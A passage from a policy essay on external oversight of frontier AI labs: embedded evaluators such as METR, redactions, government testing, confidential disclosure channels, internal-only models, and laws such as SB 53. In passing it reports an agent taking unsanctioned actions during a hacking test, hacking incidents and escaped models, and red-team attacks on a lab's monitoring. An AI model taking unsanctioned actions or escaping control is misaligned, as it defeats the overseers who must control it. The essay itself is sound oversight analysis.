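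The law also treats omissions from a prospectus more strictly than silence towards a federal agency. Investors can sue if leaving out a fact makes the prospectus misleading. Knowingly lying to an agency is a crime, but a lab that says nothing usually commits no offence unless a rule required it to disclose the information.

A prospectus is still a poor substitute for a safety report. It has to cover what matters to the value of the shares, which includes a jailbreak that might bring another export ban but may not include a finding that would mainly interest foreign spies. Lawyers also warn of even unlikely losses, because a warning protects the company if the loss occurs. Officials should therefore not treat a warning that a model might cause serious harm as the considered judgement of the people who tested it.

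### Evaluators inside the labs

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. This right is valuable because, as Milgrom's model of the salesman suggests, readers can allow for missing evidence only if they know that it is missing.

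METR's study of research speed was a hard test of these terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study lasted about eleven weeks, ending in late October. The equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time evaluators worked on it and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but used free access to Anthropic's models. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

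Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In late November Liam Byrne, chair of the British parliament's business committee, asked about the basis for the redactions. On December 4 White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is a fair one for withholding the details from OpenAI or DeepSeek, but a weaker one for withholding them from a legislature or agency that can keep a secret and does not train its own models.

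Evaluators with access to internal records are well placed to catch false statements and selective disclosure. Suppose a lab ran 200 tests and left ten worrying results out of its report. An evaluator who picks ten tests at random from the full log has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of those results. Picking fifty raises the chance to about 95%. This works only if the log is complete, and Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems, as when Anthropic's staff found the fourth hacking incident while preparing files for METR.

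METR's study could not have detected weak elicitation, because the team worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Evaluators can do hands-on work when a lab allows it. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The arrangement gave METR formal access a month after a dispute over how OpenAI's staff talked to METR, which counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted to exclude it. However, an agreed scope also gives OpenAI more control than conversations between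 researchers do.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that METR has too few people. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has; bank supervisors, by contrast, get theirs from the law.

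Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, and METR's own record partly supports the complaint that it isn't independent. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies had affected what it wrote. It had left out some unflattering claims, and a company could have dropped out without METR announcing it. But METR has also repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A captive evaluator would be unlikely to do that, so METR is still a real source of information about Anthropic.

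Even a perfectly independent evaluator would face another problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. "Risk is low" is a judgement, whereas an auditor could much more easily check a statement that a named model failed a named test, given a specified amount of training, set of tools and number of attempts.

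### Government tests and confidential reports

Government testers do better where METR's study was weakest, because they can run a model themselves and put in more effort than the lab did. This lets them catch exaggerated claims and cases where the lab didn't test hard enough, as AISI's trials of Mythos Preview showed. They also sometimes find things they weren't asked to look for. AISI reported that during one of its hacking tests, an agent running Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions.

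To check a lab's published score, testers need the lab's test settings and need to know whether it used a specially trained version of the model, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They also need lasting access to the same model, because a lab that has replaced it can blame a different result on the update. Even with this information and access, government tests reveal little about incidents inside the lab, the quality of its monitoring or when it first knew of a problem, and they cannot cover a model that the lab never submits.

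*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a confidential reporting channel that would address some of these gaps. A lab or outside evaluator that finds a dangerous capability would report it to a central coordinator, who would assess the report and pass serious ones to the agencies and companies able to prepare a defence. Some reports would be voluntary and others could be compulsory.

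In December's encryption case, Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this without a settled procedure. An established channel would have recorded when each company reported, and the coordinator could later have published the dates without revealing the weaknesses. Such a channel would mainly help with labs that report late or not at all, because it removes the fear of alerting competitors, which keeps advanced labs quiet in Ding's model. It would do little about a lab that reports a false result or never runs the test. The coordinator would also hold the industry's most dangerous findings, which foreign intelligence services would try hard to steal.

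### Models that only the lab uses

Labs could hide a capability most easily in a model that customers never see. Anthropic's August report covered one of these, which it called Model 2 and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that labs report regularly on every model that does privileged work, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can also use it. The reports would cover four subjects:

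- how capable the model is, including how it compares with the lab's public models on hacking;
- what staff use it for, how long it runs without human direction, and how many of its changes to training systems an expert reviews;
- which safeguards apply and how the lab has tested them;
- who may use the model and which uses the lab forbids.

Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report benchmark scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They accept that some of the information labs would report could help competitors. For example, a sudden shift of computing power towards internal work could suggest that a new model was doing well and prompt other labs to speed up. They therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators.

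With regular reports, the NSA would know which models to ask for. The most useful entry might simply be the date when each model became available to most of the lab's staff. METR found that these dates for Anthropic's models were among its most informative evidence, because they put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. An agency could use such dates to measure how long a lab had used a capability before disclosing it. But the lab would fill in the reports itself, so someone would still have to inspect its records.

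### Whistleblowers and legal duties

Employees can expose false statements and selective disclosure, because they may know about results the lab left out of its report. They are less likely to expose weak elicitation, since people who tested a model badly may not realise it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

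The law does not list private evaluators among the people such an employee may inform. A researcher would have much clearer protection for taking a serious concern to the attorney general than to METR, even though METR would probably understand it faster. Legislators could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list, provided the evaluators keep trade secrets confidential.

SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and the European Union also put duties on the labs themselves.

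| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Models used internally | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments | Periodic reports to the state | Reports describe a model's use in developing other models |
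| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law addresses false statements most directly. It forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It allows redactions, but a lab has to describe and justify them as far as it safely can. The lab must also keep the original text for five years, so an investigator could recover what it left out. The fines are small, however. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

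The definition of an incident also excludes many events. In California, a lab generally has to report that a model has escaped its control only if the model kills or injures someone. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified, because its direct effects were minor. The EU code comes closer to covering it, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But labs send these reports to state officials or the European Commission, so an Australian agency would still depend on the company or those officials to tell it.

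The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, so a model that stays inside an American lab may escape most of it. SB 53 does cover internal models, but only through summaries that the lab writes. Because the law lets each company write its own standards, it can punish a company for breaking them but not for making them weak. Calvin complained that the separate framework Anthropic adopted for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

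### Whether the tester should also buy or punish

The NSA sets the secret threshold for hacking ability and also wants to use the models it tests. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which took Anthropic's best models off the market in June. There are practical reasons for these arrangements. The NSA has some of the government's best hackers and knows what foreign spies are trying to do. Labs also cooperate more readily with a tester connected to a large customer or a regulator.

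The drawback is that labs have reason to be less open. Suppose a lab would lose 100 units of value from a ban and gain 6 in goodwill by submitting a model for testing, and the test has a 10% chance of leading to a ban. The expected loss is 10, which is more than the gain, so the lab doesn't submit the model. If the tester had to withhold results from the officials who impose bans unless it found a serious danger, and this cut the chance of a ban to 5%, the expected loss would fall to 5 and the lab would submit the model. If the tester also buys models, a lab that wants the contract has reason to show its model at its best and say less about its failures.

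Aviation offers a precedent for separating the roles. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, except for crimes and accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect a lab that promptly reported a jailbreak or an escaped agent, but still allow punishment for concealing one. Pilots' reports rarely describe something a hostile government would want to copy, so an AI version would need much tighter security. It would also need an exception for dangers that require immediate action.

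The case for separation is strongest for routine testing. A civilian body could have a legal right to access models for testing, borrow specialists from the NSA for classified work, and send its findings to buyers and regulators under published rules. Those agencies would still make their own decisions, but a lab would know in advance which results could lead to a restriction. Britain's AISI comes close to this arrangement because it tests models without licensing them. However, it depends on labs to grant it access, and the British intelligence agencies that got Mythos through AISI are also customers.
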